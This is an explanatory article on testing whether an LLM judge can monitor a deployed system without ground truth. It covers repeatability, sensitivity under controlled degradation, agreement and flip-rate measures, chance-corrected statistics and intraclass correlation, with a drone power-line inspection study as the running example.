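# Repeatability and perceptual sensitivity: testing whether an LLM judge can monitor a system without ground truth

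## Judging a deployed system without known correct answers

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of another system. Engineers use judges because they are faster and cheaper than human reviewers. One use is to monitor a deployed system whose correct outputs nobody knows, which makes the judge's own scores hard to check. Engineers can still test the judge by showing it the same input again to see whether the verdict stays the same, and by deliberately making an input worse to see whether the score falls.

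Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, applied both tests to an LLM judge for drones that inspect power lines. Such a drone carries a camera and a small neural network that produces a mask, the set of pixels where it detects a line. Engineers train the network on images in which people have traced the lines. In flight, fog, glare, motion blur and partly hidden lines can cause the mask to break a line in the middle, miss a stretch of it or mark a line where there is none. The network still produces a mask for every frame, and since nobody has traced the lines in the new images, the errors go unnoticed.

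Human operators now review the video or selected frames, which becomes impractical for long flights and large fleets. Hossain and colleagues propose sending each frame, with its mask drawn on top, to a ground station, where an LLM that accepts images returns a quality score from 1 to 5, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short written explanation. Safety decisions would use only the score and the confidence.

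### Why accuracy measures stop working

In the laboratory, engineers grade a mask by comparing it with one that a person has drawn. A common measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Here P is the set of pixels the network marked, and G is the set of pixels that really show a power line. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask that misses the lines entirely scores 0. The score can't be computed without G, which is the ground truth, or known correct answer. Ground truth is also needed to compute accuracy, precision, recall and the other standard measures that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists as the main way to monitor a model's performance.

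Labels for a deployed system's predictions may come late, never come, or be lost because somebody acted on the prediction. Of the 94 academic and practitioner sources reviewed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), 15 report this problem. If a model predicts that a part will fail and an engineer replaces it, nobody learns whether the part would have failed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a system's recommendation may change what happens to the patient. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology heard similar complaints in three workshops with federal agencies and outside experts. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the lack of good ground truth among the barriers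 to checking that a system still works as intended.

Some kinds of monitoring need no labels, but they don't measure whether the outputs are correct. Response times and error rates can look normal while output quality falls. Statistical tests can flag when current inputs differ from the training data, but that difference may not affect performance. If it snows, for example, a test on a drone's images alone would detect the change but not show whether the masks had got worse.

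An LLM judge is appealing because it examines the output itself, but someone then has to check whether the judge works well. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes for ground truth among the field's open problems.

### What a judge takes in and returns

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the basic form of a judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The judge receives the thing to be judged, x, and any context its operators supply, C, and returns a verdict, ŷ. For the drone, x is the image with its mask, and C is a fixed prompt that explains the scale. Each input x is an item, and each independent call of the judge on an item is a run.

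A judge can give two main kinds of verdict, a score for one output or a choice between two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used both, with a score from 1 to 10 for single answers and a choice of "A", "B" or "tie" for pairs. Scoring suits monitoring better because a deployed system usually produces only one output for each input. Choosing between two outputs is more useful for testing whether a new version of the system beats the old one. Grading against a reference answer is a third option, but it can't be used here because there is no reference.

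The word "judge" covers more than the language model. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and decision threshold as one unit, and holds that any validation applies to that unit as a whole. (The rubric is the written description of what counts as good or bad. The decoding settings control how the model picks its words.)

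MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 judges on its products' output. Each judge receives a prompt and the product's response, and returns pass or fail with a written reason. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a day when the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11%. The team spent considerable time establishing that the drop came from a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the judge, and not from a decline in the product's accuracy.

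The same team had a larger problem with false alarms. Over six months, its judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. Either judge could have been wrong in those cases. A check on synthetic test cases gave clearer evidence of false alarms, because the team confirmed only 24 of 4,002 flags as real failures.

### Two tests, and why neither is enough alone

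Repeatability is how closely a judge's verdicts agree across runs on identical inputs, with the same prompt and settings. LLMs usually produce text by sampling from likely next words, so the verdict can vary between runs. If a judge gives the same image a 4 on one run and a 2 on another, an operator who sees the score drop from 4 to 2 between two frames of a real flight cannot tell whether the mask got worse or the judge's scoring varied.

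Sensitivity is how much, and how consistently, the scores respond to a real loss of quality. Hossain and colleagues call it perceptual sensitivity when the loss is visible in an image. Testers measure sensitivity through controlled degradation, which means making an item worse in a known way, usually at several levels of severity, and comparing the new score with the old one. In the drone study, the degradations were simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow and sun flare.

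A judge can pass the repeatability test and still be useless. One that answers "4" to everything is perfectly repeatable, but it will also answer "4" to an empty mask. Hossain and colleagues warn that a model "may be deterministic yet perceptually inert". In paired comparisons, a judge that always picks the first answer would also get a perfect repeatability score, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity*. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that an earlier version of their benchmark put the correct candidate first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one. They withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

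The opposite failure is a judge that changes its score after any edit. For example, a judge might respond to the faint traces left by image-editing software. Its score would drop for every damaged copy, so it would look perfectly sensitive, but the score would drop just as far for a copy that was only cropped by a few pixels and saved again. If the judge also gave the untouched image the same score each time, as it might, it would pass both the sensitivity and repeatability tests.

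What exposes it is a control edit, a change that leaves quality as it was. Invariance is how often the verdict stays the same under such edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the formal version, adapting a distinction that Ribeiro and colleagues had drawn for testing language software. If J(x) is the verdict on item x, and T(x) is the item after an edit T, then:

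- invariance = Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged
- sensitivity = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(T(x))], over edits that change the correct verdict

The constant judge scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, while the judge that reacts to everything scores 0 for invariance and 1 for sensitivity. A plain average gives both of them 0.5, so any pass mark based on it either passes both or fails both.

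Chen and colleagues also prove that a judge's invariance and sensitivity do not limit each other. The two probabilities come from separate sets of edits, so one can construct a judge that keeps its verdict with any chosen probability on the harmless edits and changes it with any chosen probability on the others. A judge that has passed many invariance tests could therefore still have any level of sensitivity. Their working rule is to report sensitivity only alongside the same judge's invariance, and to treat it as uninterpretable when invariance falls below a threshold set in advance.

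Their formula counts a change in either direction. For monitoring, the direction also matters, because a damaged mask should score lower. Requiring the score to fall catches a judge whose scores change at random, but not one that marks down every edited file, so the control edits are still necessary.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is assessing. Making a text more formal should affect a verdict on its tone, but not on whether its claims are justified. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because changing "some" to "all" can make a fair claim false, while a thoroughly rewritten paragraph may make exactly the same claims as before.

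### Knowing the order without knowing the score

The sensitivity test needs no labels because the tester deliberately makes an output worse and so knows which version is better. For example, if the tester erases half of a correctly marked power line from a mask, a working judge should score the new mask lower than the original, even if nobody knows whether the original deserves a 3 or a 5.

Software testers have long relied on the same idea. They often test programs whose correct output is hard to determine, which they call the test oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, on roads open in both directions, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A, whatever that distance is. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (Saha, 2020)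 explains that the method is appealing because relations between outputs are usually easier to predict than the outputs themselves. The method can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, because a program may satisfy every relation and still be faulty (*Bug or not Bug?*, 2023).

*BabelJudge* (2026) applies the idea directly to judges. It takes a good answer from an existing collection, damages a copy, and labels the original as the correct choice. The judge then compares the two in both orders to reveal a habit of favouring the first answer. The labels are correct only if the damage lowers the answer's quality.

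That condition may not hold. Erasing part of a mask makes it worse if the network had found a real line, but improves it if the network had marked a fence by mistake. In the second case, a judge that raised its score would be right. *BabelJudge* starts from high-quality answers, which reduces this risk, but nobody knows which of a deployed system's new outputs are good.

In text, it is hard to write edits that are reliably harmless. Chen and colleagues made 288 edits meant to push a scientific claim beyond its evidence, and three human annotators confirmed 246 of them. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless passed the check, mostly because the annotators could not agree about edits that made a sentence longer. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a new claim. Without the human check, a tester would have counted it as an error when a judge changed its verdict in response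 to such an edit, even though the verdict should have changed.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) used a language model to write the damaged versions and test automatic measures of text quality. On question answering, the results had correlations above 0.9 with those from human ratings. The results were weaker for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, where the model may have damaged the text inconsistently. People are therefore still useful for checking the edits, but checking a sample is far less work than labelling everything a system produces.

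### What repeatability does not cover

Repeatability concerns one judge and one unchanged input, while agreement concerns different judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measures the two separately. Two perfectly repeatable judges can still disagree about every item. Yagubyan compared two OpenAI models as judges and found that they agreed on 76% of items. Agreement also doesn't show that judges are correct, since judges that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. It seems right to treat consistency with other judges as one of several checks before expert review, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) does in its study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students.

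Robustness to prompt wording is a separate property, tested by keeping the item the same and changing the instruction, for instance from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" Yagubyan found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Some disagreement between wordings is only the judge's ordinary noise, so Bellibatlu and colleagues run each of two wordings twice and subtract the agreement across wordings from the agreement on identical prompts. If a judge agrees with itself 95% of the time on an identical prompt and 90% of the time across wordings, rewording has lowered agreement by five percentage points. A monitoring team that never changes its prompt can tolerate some sensitivity to wording, but its test results hold only for that prompt.

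Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Similarly, a judge could give identical scores on every run and put every damaged mask below its original, yet score everything two points too high. An alarm set to go off below 3 would then miss masks that deserve a 1 or a 2. The judge might also be scoring the wrong thing. If its score depends on how clear the photograph is, fog will lower it whether or not the mask has got worse. Repeating the runs would not reveal either fault. Finding them requires comparing at least some of the scores with the actual quality of the masks.

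## Agreement rates across repeated runs

Different ways of counting how often a judge's verdicts match across runs can give very different numbers for the same verdicts.

### Running the test

The tester first fixes the prompt, model version and settings, all of which should match those the monitoring system will use. An important setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model should in theory always pick the most likely word. Not every model lets users set the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out.

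Fixing the version can also be difficult, because providers often offer a model under a general name and choose which version responds. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) accessed four judges under such names and checked that the server reported the same version throughout. Even then, a provider can change the hardware or software that runs the model without changing the version label.

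Test software often stores replies in a cache. When a new request exactly matches an old one, the software returns the stored reply instead of calling the model. A repeatability test sends identical requests, so five runs could produce one reply and four copies of it, with a perfect agreement rate.

Caching differs between tools. According to the *Response Cache* page of its documentation, lmms-eval, a tool for testing models that accept images, caches replies only when the request involves no random sampling, as at temperature zero. Repeatability tests at temperature zero are therefore the most likely to reuse old replies. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, numbers each repeat, so repeats within one evaluation stay distinct. But if a tester turns the cache on and reruns the whole evaluation within a week, Inspect will return the first set of replies. Promptfoo,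 another testing tool, works in a similar way, and its documentation recommends turning the cache off for repeated runs that need fresh calls.

The provider may also use a cache that the tester cannot always see. Ayyagari did not disable provider caching and so treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Adding a random string to each request would bypass the cache, but the inputs would no longer be identical, and the altered prompt could cause some of the variation.

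The tester turns off caching and calls the judge R times on each item, each time in a new context without its earlier verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used three runs in *Rating Roulette*, Hossain and colleagues used five, Ayyagari used ten, and Yagubyan used fifty.

Some calls will not return a readable verdict, and the tester should record those too. In an early trial, Ayyagari could not read about 24% of one judge's verdicts because some replies were cut off at the length limit before the verdict. Making the judge fill in a fixed form with a verdict field removed nearly all of these failures. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), each judge scored 30 specially written items before the main test, and could pass this check only if at most 10% of its first replies were unreadable.

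Dropping unreadable verdicts can make a judge look more consistent than it is. If two of an item's five verdicts are unreadable, only the other three have to match. The tester can exclude such items and report how many there were, or count "unreadable" as a separate verdict. The second option seems better for monitoring, where a missing score is also a failure.

### Exact, tolerant and joint agreement

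The simplest measure is the share of items that receive the same score on every run. Hossain and colleagues write it as:

$$A_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_r s_i^{(r)} - \min_r s_i^{(r)} = 0\right]$$

Here N is the number of items, and s with subscript i and superscript (r) is the score for item i on run r. The bracket equals 1 if the highest and lowest scores are equal, and 0 otherwise.

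For the judge's confidence, Hossain and colleagues allow a small tolerance, ε:

$$A_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_r c_i^{(r)} - \min_r c_i^{(r)} \le \epsilon\right]$$

The tolerance ε is one millionth, which allows only for tiny rounding differences in how computers store decimals. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.91 therefore count as a disagreement. A team that only needs to know whether confidence is above or below 0.5 could justify a looser tolerance, but its agreement rate would not be comparable with one based on a strict tolerance.

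If an alarm uses both numbers, both have to be stable. Joint agreement, written A with the subscript s,c, is the share of items that meet both conditions. Suppose a judge scores four images five times each:

| Image | Scores | Confidence | Scores agree | Confidence agrees | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.90 every time | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.90 four times, 0.85 once | yes | no | no |
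| 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 0.80 every time | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 every time | yes | yes | yes |

Score agreement and confidence agreement are both 75%, but joint agreement is 50%. Joint agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two separate rates.

None of the three measures depends on the size of a disagreement. Image 3 would count the same if its differing score were a 1 instead of a 4. Measures based on variance, such as the intraclass correlation, do depend on size.

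### Why the number of runs matters

All-run agreement falls as the number of runs, R, grows, because each extra run is another chance for a score to differ. If a judge gives each item its usual score 95% of the time, the chance of getting that score on all of five runs is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Over ten runs it is about 60%, although the judge is just as consistent.

There is no simple way to convert a rate at one R into a rate at another, because the answer depends on how the instability is spread over the items. The table compares that judge with one that never changes its score on 80% of items and tosses a coin between two scores on the other 20%. (For the first judge, it assumes that each item has only one alternative score.)

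| Runs | Usual score 95% of the time on every item | Fixed on 80% of items, coin toss on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 80.0% |

With two or three runs the judges look almost the same, and with ten they look very different.

A published agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that one judge gave identical scores across three runs on 94% of items. Over five runs, the judge's agreement rate could be expected to fall between about 90%, if all items were equally unstable, and 94%, if only a few items were unstable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, make the number of runs clear by including it in the measure's name, so "TARa@10" is the rate of total agreement on the answer over ten runs.

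Another solution is to average the agreement rate over all pairs of runs. More runs make this pairwise rate more precise but don't systematically lower it. It can be much higher than the rate of unanimous agreement. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, all nine LLM judgments agreed on 85.8% of the 39,698 items, while the average pair agreed on 94.1%.

Five matching verdicts also do not prove that an item is stable. By Ayyagari's 95% confidence interval, a verdict that never appears in five runs could still have a true probability as high as about 45%. A test with few runs can give a useful average over many items, but little information about any single one.

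### Two definitions of flip rate

A flip rate measures how often a repeated verdict differs, but studies define it in two ways. Yagubyan uses the minority share, which is the share of runs that do not give the most common verdict. Ayyagari uses the share of run pairs that disagree. If v stands for a possible verdict, and n with subscript v for the number of runs that return it, then:

$$\text{minority share} = 1 - \frac{\max_v n_v}{R} \qquad \text{pair share} = \frac{\text{number of disagreeing pairs}}{R(R-1)/2}$$

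Suppose a judge returns "pass" eight times and "fail" twice. The minority share is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The ten runs make 45 pairs. Each of the eight passes disagrees with each of the two fails, so the share of pairs that disagree is 16 out of 45, or 36%.

| Split over ten runs | Minority share | Pair share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 30% | 47% |
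| 5 to 5 | 50% | 56% |

For fairly stable judges, the second number is nearly twice the first, so a 5% rate in one study and a 9% rate in another could come from equally stable judges.

The minority share also tends to come out too low when there are few runs. If the verdict on an item is a coin toss, the true minority share is 50%. Three runs will all match a quarter of the time, for a measured share of 0%, and will otherwise split 2 to 1, for a share of 33%, so the measured share averages 25%. The pair share averages 50% for this item at any number of runs, which makes it the safer choice for a short test.

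Studies also differ in what they repeat. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the flip rate in that study includes both random variation and any preference for the answer shown first. Norman and colleagues report a "position flip rate", how often the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. This rate measures position bias rather than repeatability because the inputs differ.

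### How many items waver, and how strongly

Two judges can have the same average flip rate but very different patterns of disagreement across runs. Suppose each judge scores every item ten times. One splits 5 to 5 on 9% of items and never changes on the rest, while the other splits 9 to 1 on 25% of items and never changes on the rest. For both judges, the average share of pairs of runs that disagree is exactly 5%.

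The second judge occasionally gives a stray verdict. On an item where its verdicts vary, taking the majority of three runs would cut the error rate from one in ten to about one in 36. A majority vote would not help with the first judge's inconsistent items, because it has no usual verdict on them, so a human reviewer would have to decide them.

Ayyagari separates the two patterns by splitting the average into two factors:

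$$\text{average pair share} = \text{waver share} \times \text{intensity}$$

The waver share is the proportion of items whose verdict changes at least once, and the intensity is the average pair share among those items. Their product is 9% × 56% for the first judge and 25% × 20% for the second.

In Ayyagari's tests, the intensity was similar for all four judges, between 34% and 40% on the two benchmarks that compared pairs of answers. The judges differed mainly in how many items they gave inconsistent verdicts on. Most of those items were split more evenly than 9 to 1. For the main judge on one benchmark, for example, only 26% of them had a single run that disagreed with the rest.

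Both factors depend on R. The waver share is 100% minus the all-run agreement, so it rises with more runs. The intensity tends to fall, because a longer test picks up items that rarely waver. If wavering items were spread evenly over all possible two-way splits, the intensity would be 50% at five runs, 41% at ten and 37% at twenty.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

A high agreement rate may only mean that the judge gives nearly every item the same verdict. If a judge ignores its input and returns "pass" at random 95% of the time and "fail" otherwise, two runs will both return "pass" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and both return "fail" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The runs agree on 90.5% of items, although the verdicts don't depend on the items. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the same arithmetic to argue against raw agreement rates.

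Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p with subscript o, with the agreement expected by chance, p with subscript e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To measure self-agreement, the tester treats two runs of one judge as two raters. For the random judge, observed and expected agreement are both 90.5%, so kappa is 0. If another judge also passed 95% of items but agreed with itself 98% of the time, its kappa would be (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79. The raw agreement of this fairly consistent judge is only 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the random judge.

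Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of runs, and it can also cope with missing verdicts and ordered scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from all items. Alpha is 0 when verdicts on the same item differ as much as verdicts on different items, and 1 when verdicts on the same item never differ but those on different items do.

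The tester chooses how to measure disagreement. For "pass" and "fail", any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, one option is the squared difference, which puts a 4 and a 5 at a distance of 1, and a 1 and a 5 at a distance of 16. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version for ranked scores, in which the distance between two scores depends on how many of the collected scores lie between them. They tried up to ten runs, found that the number of runs had no significant effect on alpha, and settled on three.

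*MÖVE* notes that, by convention, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good. These thresholds should be applied carefully in monitoring, because both alpha and kappa depend on the mix of items. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on any item 98% of the time. If the usual verdict is a pass for half the items, kappa is 0.92. If it is a pass for 95% of them, kappa falls to 0.69, although the judge is just as consistent on each item. A deployed system that works well will produce mostly good outputs, so kappa can be low even when the judge's verdicts are stable.

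Kappa can be zero or undefined despite high agreement when nearly all the scores are the same. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. When every score is identical, expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero, so reporting kappa as 0 is a convention.

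Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, usually stays high in such cases. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report AC1 alongside kappa. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, since it uses a different model of chance agreement. The random judge has an AC1 of about 0.90, so AC1 would hide the problem that kappa exposes.

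It seems best to report raw agreement together with a chance-corrected measure and the share of each verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. If raw agreement is high but kappa is low, the tester can add more poor-quality items and check whether the judge reliably tells them apart from good ones.

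### Overlap between written explanations

Hossain and colleagues also measure how many words a judge's explanations share across runs, averaged over all images. This is weak evidence of stability, because wording and meaning can change separately. "The line is continuous from tower to tower" and "The line is not continuous from tower to tower" share seven of their eight distinct words but describe opposite results. "The mask follows the cable without a gap" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only the word "the" with it.

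Verdicts can therefore be stable even when the explanations overlap little. In the drone study, explanations of the clean images overlapped by about 41%, while all five scores matched on about 81% of those images. Atil and colleagues found a more extreme case when they gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about humorous misspellings of band names and film titles. It chose the same answer on all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but never produced the same text all ten times.

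High word overlap is not good evidence of stable reasons either, because explanations of power-line masks will tend to share words such as "line", "mask" and "visible" whichever image the judge is given. A tester who uses overlap should at least compare it with the overlap between explanations of different images. A better test of whether the reasons are stable would be to have the judge choose from a fixed list of faults, such as "broken line" or "false detection", and measure agreement on those choices.

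## Intraclass correlation and the size of run-to-run noise

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the size of disagreements between runs, which the agreement rates ignore, with how much the scores differ from item to item. Hossain and colleagues report both measures for the drone judge. Because the ICC is a ratio, the same judge can get very different values on different sets of items, so a tester also needs to know the size of the noise in score points.

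### Deriving the ICC from repeated scores

The simplest version of the ICC assumes that every score is the sum of three parts:

$$s_i^{(r)} = \mu + a_i + e_i^{(r)}$$

Here μ is the average score over all possible items, a with subscript i is how far item i's own long-run average lies from μ, and e is noise that changes from run to run. The variance of a single score is then the item variance plus the noise variance, and the ICC is the share that comes from the items:

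$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

This is also the correlation to expect between two runs over the same items.

The tester has to estimate both variances from the scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive the estimate for repeated medical measurements, and their steps carry over if patients become items and measurements become runs. They start from two quantities called mean squares:

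$$\text{MSB} = \frac{R}{N-1}\sum_{i}(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s})^2 \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{1}{N(R-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}(s_i^{(r)} - \bar{s}_i)^2$$

N is the number of items, R the number of runs, s̄ with subscript i the mean score of item i, and s̄ the mean of all the scores. MSW, the mean square within items, estimates the noise variance. MSB, the mean square between items, is R times the variance of the item means. Those means still contain some noise, because averaging R runs divides the noise variance by R but does not remove it. On average, therefore:

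$$\text{MSB} \approx R\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \qquad \text{MSW} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by R gives the item variance, (MSB − MSW)/R. Putting both estimates into the ICC and multiplying top and bottom by R gives the usual formula:

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (R-1)\,\text{MSW}}$$

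The four images from the earlier agreement example can go through this formula. Their overall mean is 3.05.

| Image | Scores | Mean | Squared distance of the mean from 3.05 | Squared distances of the scores from their own mean, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.9025 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.9025 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 0.0225 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 4.2025 | 0 |
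| Total | | | 6.03 | 0.80 |

MSB is 5 × 6.03 / 3 = 10.05, and MSW is 0.80 / 16 = 0.05. The ICC is (10.05 − 0.05) / (10.05 + 4 × 0.05), or 0.976. If the stray score on image 3 were a 1 instead of a 4, score agreement would still be 75%, but the ICC would fall to 0.909.

The formula gives a negative number when MSB is smaller than MSW, although the true ICC cannot be negative under this model. Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative result as a bad estimate, which can happen by chance, especially with few items.

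### The notation trap in the power-line paper

Hossain and colleagues give an equation of exactly this form, but they define its first term as the variance of the score across images and its second as the variance across repeated runs of the same image. The first definition is the problem, because MSB is R times the variance of the item means, not the variance itself.

Suppose the item means have a variance of 1.0, the within-item variance is 0.1, and there are five runs. MSB is then 5.0 and MSW is 0.1:

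$$\frac{5.0 - 0.1}{5.0 + 4 \times 0.1} = 0.907 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.0 - 0.1}{1.0 + 4 \times 0.1} = 0.643$$

The left-hand calculation is correct. The right-hand one follows the printed definitions literally and makes the same judge look much noisier.

The paper does not specify which calculation produced its results. A standard statistics package would have used mean squares regardless of the printed equation, so the error may be only in the notation. If the calculation contains the same error, the paper understates the judge's repeatability, and the 0.858 for clean images should be about 0.969.

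Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, print the one-way formula with (k + 1) where it should be (k − 1), using k for the number of runs. With the numbers above, their version would give 0.875. A tester who writes the calculation by hand should check it on a small example with a known answer.

### Single runs, averages and runs with an offset

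The label ICC(1,1) comes from *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), which sets out six forms of the ICC. The first number identifies the statistical model. The second is 1 if the ICC describes a single rating and k if it describes the average of k ratings.

Model 1 treats every difference between ratings of the same item as noise. Models 2 and 3 apply when the same raters score all the items, which lets us estimate each rater's tendency to score high or low. ICC(2,1) counts those tendencies as error, so it measures absolute agreement between ratings. ICC(3,1) leaves them out and measures only whether the raters put the items in the same order with the same gaps between them.

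The choice can matter a great deal. Shrout and Fleiss applied all six forms to one set of scores, in which four raters had each scored six subjects:

| Model | Single rating | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The raters differed greatly in how generous they were. *Intraclass Correlation*, a book chapter that reprints the scores, gives their averages as 7.67, 2.5, 4.33 and 6.67.

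For repeated runs of one LLM judge, model 1 is usually a reasonable choice. Each call is independent, so the third run on one image has no special connection to the third run on another. Model 1 may be less suitable if the tester goes through the whole image set once a day for five days. Suppose the provider alters the model before the last pass, and every score in that pass drops by one point. The drop creates a between-run variance of 0.20. With an item variance of 1.44 and a noise variance of 0.36, ICC(3,1) stays at 0.80, while ICC(2,1) falls to 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.20 + 0.36), or 0.72. The drop would affect an alarm with a fixed threshold, so a monitoring team should want ICC(2,1), which counts it.

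Koo and Li recommend a two-way model with absolute agreement for any repeated measurement. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rating forms instead of choosing a model in advance. If the three nearly agree, there is no sign of an offset between runs, and ICC(1,1) is adequate. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), scores were systematically higher in some runs than in others, and ICC(1,1) is no longer a valid estimate. Calculating all three seems better for an LLM judge accessed through a provider, since the tester often can't know whether anything changed between runs.

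The second number in the label matters as much as the first. Averaging several runs cancels some of the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC of an average of K runs from the ICC of one run, ρ:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

If a single run has an ICC of 0.50, the average of three runs has an ICC of 0.75, and it takes nine runs to reach 0.90. The formula assumes independent runs, so averaging copies of a cached reply would not improve reliability.

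An ICC of 0.95 for the average of five runs corresponds to only 0.79 for a single run. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of acted speech, one set of listeners' ratings had an ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average across raters. A monitoring team that will call the judge once per frame needs the single-run figure, even if its repeatability test used five runs.

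### How the choice of items changes the ICC

Suppose a judge's noise variance is 0.36, so its scores for any one item have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs. On a test set with an item variance of 1.44, the ICC is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.36), or 0.80. On a set of more similar items, with a variance of 0.36, the ICC falls to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 0.50, even though the judge is equally noisy.

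*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, although its ICCs compare raters with one another, not repeated runs. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score from six LLMs differed from the average score from twelve people by about 10% of the scale on each of two benchmarks. The ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity (STS-B) and 0.582 for summary quality (SummEval). An error of the same size lowered the ICC more on SummEval because its ratings varied less from item to item.

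Pooling different kinds of items can inflate the ICC. Li and colleagues found an ICC of 0.944 among the six LLMs across all six benchmarks, but only 0.573 on SummEval alone, and call the effect a "reliability illusion". The same could happen with drone images. Suppose a judge has an ICC of 0.50 on clear images and also on foggy ones, with item and noise variances of 0.36 in each group, and that fog lowers the average score by three points. In an equal mix, the gap between the groups adds 2.25 to the item variance, and the ICC rises to 0.88. The judge would still be no better at telling one clear image from another, which would be most of its work on an ordinary day.

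The tester should therefore report the within-item standard deviation beside the ICC:

$$s_w = \sqrt{\text{MSW}}$$

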